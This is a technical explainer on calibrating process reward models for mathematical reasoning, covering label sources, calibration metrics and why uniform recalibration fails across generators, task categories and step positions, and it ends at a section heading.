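# Quantile regression for calibrating process reward models by task category and reasoning-step position

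## Process reward models and calibrated probabilities

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores a partial solution to a problem after each reasoning step. A separate language model, the generator, writes the solution. Researchers developed PRMs largely on mathematics problems, where one early mistake can ruin the rest of the solution. They use PRMs mostly to pick the best of several attempts or to steer an attempt while the generator is still writing. The score usually lies between 0 and 1, and people often interpret it as the probability that the solution will end with the correct answer. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) found that the scores overestimated this probability. They retrained PRMs with a new output layer, a quantile head, which predicts several quantiles of the probability instead of one score. This worked better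 than simpler corrections, and they credited the advantage to context, such as the question's category and the current step's position.

### One problem, three steps

Here is a small algebra problem, reworded from *Let's Verify Step by Step* by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023). A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. What is the numerator? A generator might begin as follows, with a PRM scoring the work at each point (the scores are illustrative):

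| Step position | What the generator adds | Raw score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet, only the question | 0.88 |
| 1 | Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7 | 0.91 |
| 2 | Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.93 |
| 3 | Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.97 |

One more line gives x = 14, which is correct. If the generator had failed to double the 7 and written 5x = 6x − 7, that equation would have led to x = 7, which is wrong because 7/14 is not 2/5. A good PRM's score should drop sharply at that line, say to 0.10.

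The prefix is the question together with the steps so far. Each score depends on the whole prefix, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the PRM scores a step without access to the rest of the solution.

### Where the labels come from

People or software must label the steps used to train a PRM. Lightman and colleagues paid people to label each step positive, negative or neutral (for ambiguous cases), and used only the labels up to the first wrong step for training. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

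Paying people to label each reasoning step is expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels the steps automatically. From a given step, a language model finishes the solution several times, and a program compares the final answer of each completion, or rollout, with the known one. The "soft" label is the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer, and the "hard" label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues ran eight rollouts per step and trained on the hard labels, mainly because those fit a standard language-model training pipeline.

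A third source of labels is another language model acting as judge. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, had a 72-billion-parameter model check solutions step by step. For the PRMs they released, they used eight rollouts to produce hard labels, then discarded any solution where the judge and the rollouts disagreed about the error's location. In one trial, about 40% of 860,000 samples passed this filter. One of the released models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is the main PRM that Park and colleagues later tested.

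### A correct step versus a solution that will end correctly

Human markers and judge models label whether a step is correct, while rollout-based labels estimate how often continuations from that step reach a correct final answer.

Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained on each kind of label. On ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds the first wrong step in a solution, the PRM trained on human marks scored 56.5 from 264,000 samples. The PRM trained on judge labels scored 46.5 and the one trained on rollout labels 40.1, each from 860,000 samples. These scores are average F1, which here combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on flawless ones. The order reversed when the same PRMs were used to pick the best of eight finished solutions, with 64.9% correct for human marks, 65.3% for the judge and 65.9% for rollouts. These gaps are too small to rely on alone, but the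 larger ProcessBench gaps suggest that a PRM trained on rollouts has learned something other than spotting errors.

Some authors use "PRM" for a model of step correctness and others for a model of eventual success, as noted in a footnote in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026). Zhang and colleagues would reserve the name for models of step correctness and call models of eventual success value models. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) makes the same distinction among PRM labels, but classifies Zhang and colleagues' own labels as value labels.

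Whether a partial solution is free of errors doesn't determine how likely it is to end in a correct answer. Before the first step, a solution contains no errors, yet Lightman and colleagues' generator solved one of their trigonometry problems in only 0.1% of attempts. A solution can also reach the correct answer despite a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues manually checked a sample of solutions with correct final answers and found flawed reasoning in a substantial share of them, with a larger share on harder problems. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines correctness for whole prefixes, so once a prefix contains an error, every extension of it also counts as erroneous. The probability of a correct final answer, however, can rise again after a mistake if the generator corrects it.

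The notion that matters for calibration here is the forward-looking one. Park and colleagues call it the success probability. For a question *q*, the first *t* steps *x*₁…*x*ₜ and a generator *G*, it is

$$p_G(q, x_{1:t}) = \Pr(G \text{ reaches a correct final answer} \mid q, x_{1:t}).$$

The subscript *G* matters because a prefix's success probability depends on the generator that continues it, including the generator's sampling settings. In Park and colleagues' tests on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Llama-3.2-1B gave a correct answer on 22.6% of single attempts and Qwen-2.5-7B on 79.9%. These figures are success probabilities at step position 0, averaged over the same questions. Later work such as *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) keeps this generator-dependent definition.

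A success probability cannot be observed directly, so Park and colleagues estimated it by generating eight solutions to each question and running eight rollouts from every prefix of every solution. The share of a prefix's rollouts that end correctly is its empirical success rate. Li and colleagues stress that this label is noisy. If the true probability is 0.5, eight rollouts give exactly four successes only 27% of the time.

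Hard labels are a different matter, because they are off even on average. If a prefix has success probability 0.25, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 0.90. A PRM that had learned unfiltered hard labels perfectly would therefore output 0.90 for a prefix that fails three times in four. It would be doing exactly what its training asked. (A judge filter like Zhang and colleagues' changes this arithmetic, though it does not turn the labels into success rates.)

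### Calibration and ranking

A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should turn out right. For a PRM whose score is supposed to be a success probability, the condition is that for every value *s*,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_G \mid \text{score} = s\,] = s.$$

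Calibration holds on average over a particular population of prefixes, so a calibrated PRM may become miscalibrated when the questions are harder or the generator is weaker, even if its weights stay the same.

The usual applications of PRMs never needed calibration because they use the scores only to rank candidates. In best-of-N, the generator writes N complete solutions, the PRM scores each one, and the highest-scoring one is selected. Beam search works on unfinished solutions. At each round it holds K prefixes, has the generator propose M possible next steps for each, scores all K × M extended prefixes, and keeps the top K.

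Applying a strictly increasing transformation to a PRM's scores doesn't change how they rank solutions. For example, squaring the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 gives 0.81, 0.64 and 0.36. The highest-scoring solution is the same, but at most one of the two sets can be calibrated, so good ranking is not evidence of calibration. Lightman and colleagues noted that their large PRM was slightly biased towards positive labels, so when they used it to label data, they counted a step as wrong if its predicted probability of being negative exceeded 20%. The same PRM still picked a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems when choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem.

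The argument holds for whichever single number decides the ranking, but a finished solution has many step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, Wang and colleagues take the lowest, and Zhang and colleagues find that for PRMs trained on rollouts the last score works better than either. An increasing transformation of the step scores preserves a ranking by the lowest or last score but can change a ranking by product. If one solution has step scores 0.9 and 0.5 and another has 0.7 and 0.7, the second ranks higher by product, 0.49 to 0.45. If recalibration then lowers 0.7 to 0.6 and leaves the other values unchanged, the first ranks higher, 0.45 to 0.36.

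Any decision that depends on the size of a process reward model's score needs that score to be calibrated. The main such decision in Park and colleagues' work is how many solutions to sample for a given question, since a question with a success probability of 0.5 needs far fewer attempts than one with a probability of 0.05.

### Measuring the error

Park and colleagues report four measures, each of which compares a predicted probability ŷ with a label *y*, in their case the empirical success rate. Six invented predictions are enough to show how the measures behave:

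| Prefix | Score ŷ | Empirical success rate *y* | ŷ − *y* | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.0100 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.1225 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| F | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.0400 |

The Brier score is the mean of the squared differences, here 0.2375/6, or about 0.040. The positive Brier score squares only the overestimates and counts everything else as zero, which removes prefix A and leaves 0.2275/6, or about 0.038. Nearly all the error in this table therefore comes from overestimates. The ranking is still correct, since no prefix outscores one with a higher success rate.

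Expected calibration error (ECE) works on groups. It sorts the predictions into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the average label in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{average score in } b - \text{average label in } b\,\bigr|.$$

With two bins split at 0.5, prefixes A to D have an average score of 0.75 and an average rate of 0.625, a gap of 0.125. Prefixes E and F have an average score of 0.30 and an average rate of 0.125, a gap of 0.175. The ECE is (4 × 0.125 + 2 × 0.175)/6, or about 0.142. Average calibration error (ACE) weights every bin equally, so here it is the mean of the two gaps, 0.150. Sparsely filled bins therefore count for more in ACE than in ECE, which matters when most scores are near one end of the range.

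Binning has a serious weakness, which Park and colleagues acknowledge. A predictor that ignores its input can get a perfect score. Replacing all six scores with the average success rate, 2.75/6 or about 0.458, puts every prediction in one bin, where the average score equals the average label. The ECE is then exactly zero, and so is the ACE. Both are better than the values for the original scores, which ranked the prefixes without a mistake. The Brier score, however, worsens from 0.040 to 0.113. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) makes the same point about constant predictors, and judges its own methods by the Brier score and the logarithmic loss because both reward probabilities that are informative as well as calibrated.

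Even a perfect forecaster usually has a Brier score above zero. With eight rollouts per prefix, a model that predicted every success probability *p* exactly would still have an average squared error of *p*(1 − *p*)/8 because the labels are noisy. This error is at most about 0.031, so a Brier score of 0.08 on such labels may include up to that much unavoidable error.

In the table above, mapping 0.90 to 1.00, 0.80 to 0.75, 0.70 to 0.50 and so on reduces all four measures to zero. This is uniform recalibration, which applies the same function of the raw score to every question and step. It works here because no two of the six prefixes share a score. A real PRM scores many thousands of prefixes, so prefixes from easy and hard questions, or from the first step and the twentieth, can share a score. Contextual calibration makes the correction depend on the question and the prefix as well as the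 score. Does this do better than one map for all scores?

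## Why one score can mean different chances of success

A single map from raw scores to success probabilities is good enough if prefixes with the same raw score have about the same average success probability, wherever they come from. If they don't, the map gives a compromise value that is wrong for many of them. Raw scores may not reflect differences between generators, kinds of problem, or early and late steps. There is good evidence of this for generators and source datasets, but the case for step position is mostly theoretical.

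### The generator

A PRM doesn't see which model will continue a prefix. Before the first step it has only the question, so every generator gets the same score. An experiment on sampling budgets by Park and colleagues shows how high that score can be. A question got a single attempt if its raw score was at least 0.99, and more attempts otherwise. With raw scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the average was about 1.04 attempts per question on MATH500. It was about 1.25 on AIME24-25, the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. So at least 480 of the 500 MATH500 questions and at least 45 of the 60 AIME questions must have scored 0.99 or more before the generator had written anything. The six generators in the study solved between 0.4% and 14.1% of the AIME questions on a single attempt. (As a judgment of step correctness, 0.99 would be reasonable here.)

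Park and colleagues also plotted histograms of the raw score minus the empirical success rate, over prefixes of all lengths. Most of the mass is on the positive side, the side of overestimation, and some of the histograms have a peak near 1. A prefix lands there when its score is close to 1 and nearly all its rollouts fail. Park and colleagues say the problem gets worse with weaker generators and with harder questions. Their own error figures support the part about weaker generators on MATH500 but not on AIME:

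| Generator | Correct on MATH500 | Raw Brier score, MATH500 | Correct on AIME | Raw Brier score, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.241 | 0.4% | 0.194 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.205 | 2.7% | 0.227 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.154 | 9.3% | 0.330 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.101 | 8.9% | 0.289 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.161 | 7.8% | 0.385 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.148 | 14.1% | 0.414 |

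On MATH500 the error mostly falls as the generator gets better, but on AIME the weakest generator has the smallest error and the strongest has the largest. Overestimates make up at least 96% of the squared error on AIME for every generator, so the ECE is close to the average score minus the average success rate. The ECE is 0.24 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.51 for R1-Qwen-7B. Since Llama-3.2-1B almost never succeeds on AIME, its prefixes must have scored only about 0.24 on average, probably because a one-billion-parameter model makes visible mistakes on these problems and the PRM scores them low. R1-Qwen-7B's text looks much more like a solution, but it usually fails anyway. So the score carries some information about the generator, through the text, but that information can mislead.

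The two R1 models, trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, differ from the others on MATH500 too. Overestimates make up 71% of their squared error, compared with 92% for Llama-3.2-1B, so underestimates make up a larger share. This may be because models of this kind often go back and correct their own mistakes, so a wrong step lowers their chance of success less than it would for another generator.

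Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts. Let *G*₁ be the generator whose rollouts supplied the PRM's labels, *G*₂ the generator now in use, and *s* the raw score of some prefix. Then

$$s - p_{G_2} = \underbrace{(s - p_{G_1})}_{\text{PRM error}} + \underbrace{(p_{G_1} - p_{G_2})}_{\text{generator mismatch}}.$$

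Suppose a prefix scores 0.85, the labelling generator would succeed from it 80% of the time, and the small model in use would succeed 30% of the time. The total error is 0.55, of which 0.05 is PRM error (also called PRM uncertainty) and 0.50 is mismatch (also called policy uncertainty). Better training on the same labels can remove only the 0.05. If the generator in use is stronger than the labelling one, the mismatch is negative and the PRM may underrate its chance of success.

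The equation is true of any three numbers, so the size of the two terms in practice is what matters. Qiao and colleagues tested this on problems with images. They added a small output network to InternVL3-8B, a vision-language model, and trained it as a PRM on a dataset labelled with rollouts from the older InternVL2.5 models. They held out all of one subset, Geometry3K, and a fifth of every other subset from training.

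To isolate PRM error, they compared the scores with success rates from the original labelling rollouts, so that there was no mismatch. On held-out problems from MathV360K, a subset the PRM had trained on, the errors centred on zero with some spread. On Geometry3K, the errors were much larger. They then ran 16 rollouts from each prefix with a weak generator, InternVL2.5-2B. The scores now tended to overestimate success, both on held-out problems from UniGeo, another training subset, and more strongly on MathVision, a benchmark outside the training data.

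The second pair of tests measures total error, not just the mismatch. Isolating the mismatch would require rollouts from both generators on the same prefixes. The UniGeo result comes closest to doing this. PRM error on familiar problems like UniGeo's should centre near zero, as it did on MathV360K, so a consistent bias is hard to attribute to anything but the weak generator. On MathVision, both the problems and the generator are new to the PRM, so either could cause the error.

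Overestimation isn't limited to weak generators, either. In their main tests, Qiao and colleagues used InternVL3-8B, a newer model than those that produced the labels, and overestimates still made up 95% of a standard PRM's squared error on MathVision.

Some of the PRM error probably comes from the training data. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that even a solution that ends wrongly often has many correct steps before the first bad one, so correct labels can outnumber incorrect ones. PRMs trained on such data often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. In *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark of step-level errors, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B classified 90.8% of correct steps correctly but only 42.9% of wrong ones. A PRM that misses more than half of the wrong steps will often still give a high score after the probability of success has fallen sharply. But Skywork-PRM-7B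 had the opposite bias on the same benchmark, classifying 93.0% of wrong steps correctly and only 22.7% of correct ones.

The decomposition fits best when the labels are success rates. With hard labels, the "PRM error" term also includes the inflation those labels introduce.

### Task category

The clearest measured differences are between source datasets. In Park and colleagues' study, the raw ECE for Qwen-2.5-7B goes from 0.10 on MATH500 to 0.35 on AIME, with the PRM and the generator unchanged. Qiao and colleagues measured a standard PRM on four image-based benchmarks, with 1,000 prefixes from each and two different generators:

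| Benchmark | InternVL3-8B, correct | Raw ECE | Qwen3-VL-8B, correct | Raw ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 29.9% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.28 |
| MathVerse (vision only) | 45.1% | 0.29 | 50.5% | 0.22 |
| MMStar | 66.3% | 0.27 | 56.7% | 0.24 |
| MathVista | 65.9% | 0.15 | 70.3% | 0.16 |

Difficulty explains only part of this. The hardest benchmark has the largest error with both generators, but InternVL3-8B does equally well on MMStar and MathVista, and the PRM's calibration error is still nearly twice as large on MMStar. That gap of 0.12 is far bigger than the variation between training runs (standard deviations of 0.035 and 0.008). So knowing a benchmark's difficulty wouldn't be enough to correct the score, and knowing which benchmark a question came from would help.

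*Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports miscalibration on difficult problems within one dataset, although for a judge of finished answers and not a PRM. The judge's probabilities had been adjusted with a single two-parameter correction, fitted on 1,024 labelled answers to MATH problems. On answers from the model it was helping to train, its ECE was fairly low, at 0.074. But on 1,758 problems that this model had mostly failed before training, the judge gave an average probability of 0.28, while the true accuracy was 0.17.

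Choosing problems because the model fails on them makes almost any forecaster look overconfident on those problems. This is also why category matters. If a score is right on average over a mixed set of problems but too high on the hard ones, it must be too low on the others. A correction that took difficulty into account could fix both errors.

MATH500 questions have subject and difficulty labels, but Park and colleagues report raw calibration errors only for each dataset as a whole. We therefore can't tell from their results whether calibration differs between subjects such as algebra and geometry, or whether a PRM that overrates AIME problems also overrates the geometry questions in MATH500.

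### Step position

The case for step position starts from the definition of success probability. Write *p*ₜ for the success probability after *t* steps. A generator's chance of success from a prefix is the average of its chances after each possible next step, weighted by how likely it is to write that step:

$$p_t = \sum_x \Pr(G \text{ writes } x \mid \text{prefix}) \; p_{t+1}(\text{prefix} + x) = \mathbb{E}[\,p_{t+1} \mid \text{prefix}\,].$$

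A sequence with this property is called a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026), which applies the idea to text generation, describes it as a fair game in which your expected holdings after the next round equal your current holdings, whatever has happened so far. Similarly, a solution's chance of success may rise or fall as the solution goes on, but the expected change is zero.

It follows that the average success probability stays where it started. The spread behaves differently. Because the expected change is zero from every prefix, the cross term drops out when we expand the variance, leaving

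$$\mathrm{Var}(p_{t+1}) = \mathrm{Var}(p_t) + \mathbb{E}\big[(p_{t+1} - p_t)^2\big].$$

The last term can't be negative, so the spread never shrinks. It stops growing once every solution has an answer and every success probability is 0 or 1.

Take a question that the generator solves half the time. Its first step is either a good idea or a bad one, with equal chances, and its second step settles the answer:

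| Step position | Possible success probabilities | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 or 0.2, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1 or 0, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A partial solution scored 0.8 ends correctly 80% of the time, and one scored 0.2 does so 20% of the time, so each score equals the chance of success.

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method for training reasoning models, describes the same process as Bayesian updating. Each new piece of text multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of how often it appears in successful solutions to how often it appears in failed ones. In the example, the good first step appears in 80% of successes and 20% of failures, so it raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.8.

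All this assumes one generator with fixed sampling settings and no selection among its prefixes. Beam search selects prefixes by score, so if the scores predict success, the average success probability of the prefixes rises from round to round.

The spread also needn't grow smoothly. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) estimated the success probability before and after individual steps on MATH problems and found that most steps hardly changed it, while a few accounted for most of the change. In one example from *TPPO*, Wang and colleagues estimated a drop of 0.992 when the generator wrongly gave x = 0 as the only solution. In another, a correct counting step raised the estimate by 0.430. Position is therefore only a rough guide to how much of a solution's outcome is already settled, since step 5 may come before the decisive step in one solution and after it in another.

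### Reading a noisy score early and late

The same PRM score can mean different chances of success at different steps because scores are noisy, and how far to trust a noisy score depends on how much the true chance of success varies. If scores were exact, a score of 0.9 would mean a 90% chance of success regardless of position, whether at step 1 or step 20.

Suppose the score is the success probability plus an error that averages zero and is unrelated to it. (Real PRM errors lean upwards, as we have seen, so this is a simplification.) Let *m* be the average success probability at some position, *v* its variance there, and *n* the variance of the noise. The best linear estimate of the success probability from the score *s* is

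$$\hat{p} = m + \frac{v}{v + n}\,(s - m).$$

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between prefixes. Suppose *m* is 0.5, *n* is 0.04 and the score is 0.9. Early in the solutions, *v* = 0.01, so the fraction is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.58. Nearly every prefix there has a success probability close to 0.5, so a score of 0.9 is mostly luck. Late in the solutions, *v* = 0.20, so the fraction and the estimate are both 0.83. Prefixes with high success probabilities are common there, and the score is probably right.

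The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale, where a score of 0.1 implies a 0.42 chance of success for early prefixes and 0.17 for late ones. Calibration therefore has to move early scores towards the average, lowering high ones and raising low ones. A single linear map fitted to an equal mix of these early and late prefixes would turn 0.9 into 0.79, which is 0.21 too high for the early ones and 0.04 too low for the late ones.

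The generator and task category also affect the success probability that a score implies, because they change *m*. Qwen-2.5-7B solves about 80% of MATH500 questions and 9% of AIME questions on one attempt. With *v* at 0.05 and *n* at 0.04 in both cases, a score of 0.9 from an unbiased PRM implies a success probability of 0.86 on MATH500 and 0.54 on AIME.

Position can also change *m*, despite the martingale. The average stays fixed only if we keep counting finished solutions at their final value of 0 or 1. The solutions still running at step 20 are a selected group, so their average can differ. Suppose half of a generator's attempts at a question finish by step 10 and are right 80% of the time, while the other half are still running at step 20 and end up right 20% of the time. The overall average is 0.5, but the average among those still running is 0.2. The difference could as easily go the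 other way, if the short solutions were careless guesses and the long ones contained careful checking. We need data to tell which is true of a given generator.

This kind of selection probably affects Park and colleagues' calibration data. They say solutions typically have 20 or more steps, and they ran rollouts from every prefix, so a 40-step solution supplies four times as many training examples as a 10-step one.

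Several benchmarks test how well models catch errors at different positions. In *PRMBench* (2025), PRMs such as Math-Shepherd-7B and ReasonEval-7B gradually became better at judging wrong steps the later those steps came, while the performance of proprietary language models changed little. *MPBench* (2025), which uses problems with images, found that judgments of single steps depended little on position and sometimes improved at later steps. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a reward model that scores whole responses was better at noticing errors near the end.

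If late scores are less noisy, they should be trusted even more than the formula implies. Halving the late noise variance to 0.02 would raise the estimate from 0.83 to 0.86. *Socratic-PRMBench* also reports that models tend to flag errors later than they occur, which would leave the score too high for a while after a mistake.

However, these tests measure error detection, and a PRM can get better at spotting wrong steps without its probabilities becoming more accurate. No one appears to have published PRM calibration error by step index, although the data to calculate it exist. Qiao and colleagues drew their test prefixes from different points along each solution but reported the errors for all positions together.

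## Uniform recalibration and its limits

Uniform recalibration leaves the PRM itself unchanged. Fitting the map takes a calibration set, a collection of prefixes with known raw scores and empirical success rates. Park and colleagues compared their quantile head with three methods of this kind: temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning. Qiao and colleagues later used the same three. Here is what each does to six made-up prefixes, whose raw scores are too high in the upper half of the range and too low in the lower half:

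| Raw score | Empirical success rate | Temperature scaling, T = 2 | Isotonic regression | Histogram binning, 3 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.813 | 0.875 | 0.750 |
| 0.90 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.750 |
| 0.60 | 0.250 | 0.551 | 0.313 | 0.250 |
| 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.396 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.313 |

### How the three methods work

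Temperature scaling works on logits, the unbounded numbers from which a network computes its probabilities. A PRM typically has one logit for "good" and one for "bad". If *z* is the first minus the second, the raw score is σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Temperature scaling divides both logits by a positive number *T*, the temperature, so the corrected score is

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(z/T).$$

Temperature scaling raises the odds of success to the power 1/*T*. A score of 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1. At *T* = 2 these become the square root, 3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.75. A *T* above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and a *T* below 1 moves them away from it. The only parameter to fit is *T*, which Guo and colleagues chose by logarithmic loss. Park and colleagues suggest using a calibration metric such as the Brier score, which for these six prefixes is lowest near *T* = 2.

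Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function of the score with the smallest squared error on the calibration set. The usual algorithm is pool adjacent violators, which *PAV and the ROC convex hull* (Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil, 2007) explains with a worked example. The algorithm sorts the prefixes by score and starts by predicting each one's success rate. From the lowest score to the highest, the rates in the table are 0.25, 0.375, 0.25, 0.625, 0.75 and 0.875. Only the second and third are out of order, so the algorithm replaces both with their average, about 0.313.

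A merge can create a new conflict. In Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil's example, where every label is 0 or 1, the algorithm first averages a 0 and a 1 to get 1/2. The case with the next higher score has a label of 0, which is below 1/2, so all three cases merge at 1/3. Merging stops when no value is out of order.

Histogram binning divides the range of scores into bins and replaces each score with the average success rate in its bin. With three bins of equal width, 0.10 and 0.30 share the bottom bin and get 0.313, 0.60 is alone in the middle bin and gets 0.25, and the other three get 0.75. The prefix with a raw score of 0.60 now ranks below the one with 0.10, a reversal that cannot happen with isotonic regression. Zadrozny and Elkan (2001), in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, used ten bins with equal numbers of examples. They kept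 the number small so that each bin would average more labels and give a less noisy estimate, though this loses detail. Park and colleagues used bins of equal width, which is awkward for PRMs because so many of their scores are close to 1. With ten such bins, every score above 0.9 gets the same corrected value.

### Why temperature scaling can't cross 0.5

Dividing *z* by a positive temperature *T* never changes its sign, so a raw score above 0.5 stays above 0.5, approaching it as *T* grows. In the table, the prefix with a raw score of 0.60 succeeds a quarter of the time, but no temperature can lower its score to 0.25.

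Temperature scaling keeps each score on the same side of 0.5, which is good for a classifier that has to choose between labels because its choices stay the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) calls preserving accuracy a defining characteristic of the method. But 0.5 has no special meaning for a success probability. If a generator never solves a question and the raw score is 0.99, the squared error after temperature scaling is still above 0.25. Such cases must be common for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, where it almost never succeeds and most questions score at least 0.99 before the first step.

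Unlike temperature scaling, other uniform methods can move a score across 0.5. Isotonic regression and binning can assign any value to any score range. Platt scaling, an older relative of temperature scaling, computes σ(*az* + *b*), where the shift *b* can move a score across 0.5. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −4, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.14. The shift can be most of the correction a model needs. When *Calibrated Decision Rewards* fitted Platt scaling to its own judge on MATH problems, *a* was 1.04, which left the scale almost unchanged.

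### Equal scores get equal corrections

The limit that all uniform methods share is that two prefixes with the same raw score always get the same corrected score.

Suppose a PRM gives a raw score of 0.8 to many algebra prefixes and to equally many number theory prefixes. The algebra prefixes have a success probability of 0.8 and the number theory prefixes 0.4. The single value with the smallest squared error is the average, 0.6:

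| | Success probability | Error of the raw score | Error of the corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Number theory | 0.4 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Average error | | +0.2 | 0 |
| Average squared error | | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The corrected score is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of completions from these prefixes succeed. But it is wrong for every prefix, including the algebra ones, whose predictions were exactly right before the correction. As *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) puts it, the "errors compensate".

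The 0.04 is a floor: no function of the raw score can do better here. In general, let *s* be the raw score, *p* the success probability, *f* any uniform correction, and *c*(*s*) the average success probability among prefixes with score *s*. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(s)-p)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(s)-c(s))^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(p \mid s)\big]}_{\text{error floor}}.$$

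The cross term disappears because, at any given score, *p* differs from *c*(*s*) by zero on average. A perfect uniform correction sets *f* equal to *c* and removes the first term. The second is the average variance of success probability among prefixes with the same score, and *f* doesn't appear in it. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study this second term under the name of grouping loss and find it in both vision and language networks. (A Brier score computed from rollouts also includes the label noise described earlier.)

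Perez-Lebel and colleagues also show how to divide the floor. Let *k* be some piece of context, such as the subject. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(p \mid s)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[p \mid s,k] \mid s)\big]}_{\text{context could remove}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(p \mid s,k)\big]}_{\text{would remain}}.$$

In the example, the subject accounts for the whole 0.04, so a correction that used it would make no error. Now suppose half the number theory prefixes have a success probability of 0.2 and half have 0.6. Their average is still 0.4, but the floor rises to 0.06. Correcting by subject removes 0.04 and leaves 0.02. Adding step position would remove the rest if the 0.2 prefixes all came from early steps and the 0.6 prefixes from late ones, but would remove nothing if position were unrelated to which prefixes had which probability.

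For a fixed generator, the whole prefix determines the success probability, so a model that used the prefix perfectly would have no floor. A real model learns from a limited calibration set, and what it learns determines how much of the floor it can remove.

The hypothetical gap between subjects is modest compared with a real one between datasets. At least 480 questions from MATH500 and 45 from AIME score 0.99 or more before the first step. Qwen-2.5-7B averages about 400 correct answers out of 500 on MATH500. At most 20 of these can come from the lower-scoring questions, since there are no more than 20 such questions, so the high-scoring questions have an average success probability of at least 0.79. On AIME the model averages 5.3 correct answers, so even if all of them came from the high-scoring questions, the average there would be at most 0.12. In an equal mix of the two high-scoring groups,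 any single corrected value would have an average squared error of at least 0.11.

Scores vary within each group, so an isotonic map could separate the groups somewhat if AIME questions tended to score 0.991 and MATH500 questions 0.999. Ten equal-width bins couldn't separate them at all, because both scores would fall in the same bin. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that binning generally raises the lowest error recalibration can reach, because it merges prefixes whose raw scores carried some information about their chances of success.

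### When the mix of problems changes

Guo and colleagues assume that the calibration set and the test set come from the same distribution. Suppose we fit the correction of 0.6 on an even mix of algebra and number theory, then use it on a test set that is 90% number theory. The true average success probability at that score is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44, so the correction that was perfectly calibrated on the even mix is too high by 0.16.

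The average squared error is still 0.04, because 0.6 is equally far from both subjects' success probabilities. The floor has fallen to 0.0144, since most prefixes with this score now have the same success probability. The other 0.0256 is calibration error, which refitting on the new mix would remove. A correction that used the subject as an input would not need refitting, because it would predict 0.8 for algebra and 0.4 for number theory in any mix, as long as those two values held.

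A correction that uses context protects against a new mix of familiar categories, but much less against a category missing from the calibration set. If geometry prefixes scored 0.8 have a success probability of 0.1, neither the uniform correction nor the context-dependent one can learn this from a calibration set of only algebra and number theory. Going from MATH to AIME involves some of both changes, because AIME has a larger share of hard problems and also includes problems harder than most in the calibration set.

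*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that when a reward model helps train a generator, its score distribution changes as the generator improves, so a map fitted at an earlier checkpoint stops being valid.

### Do the errors have to share a direction?

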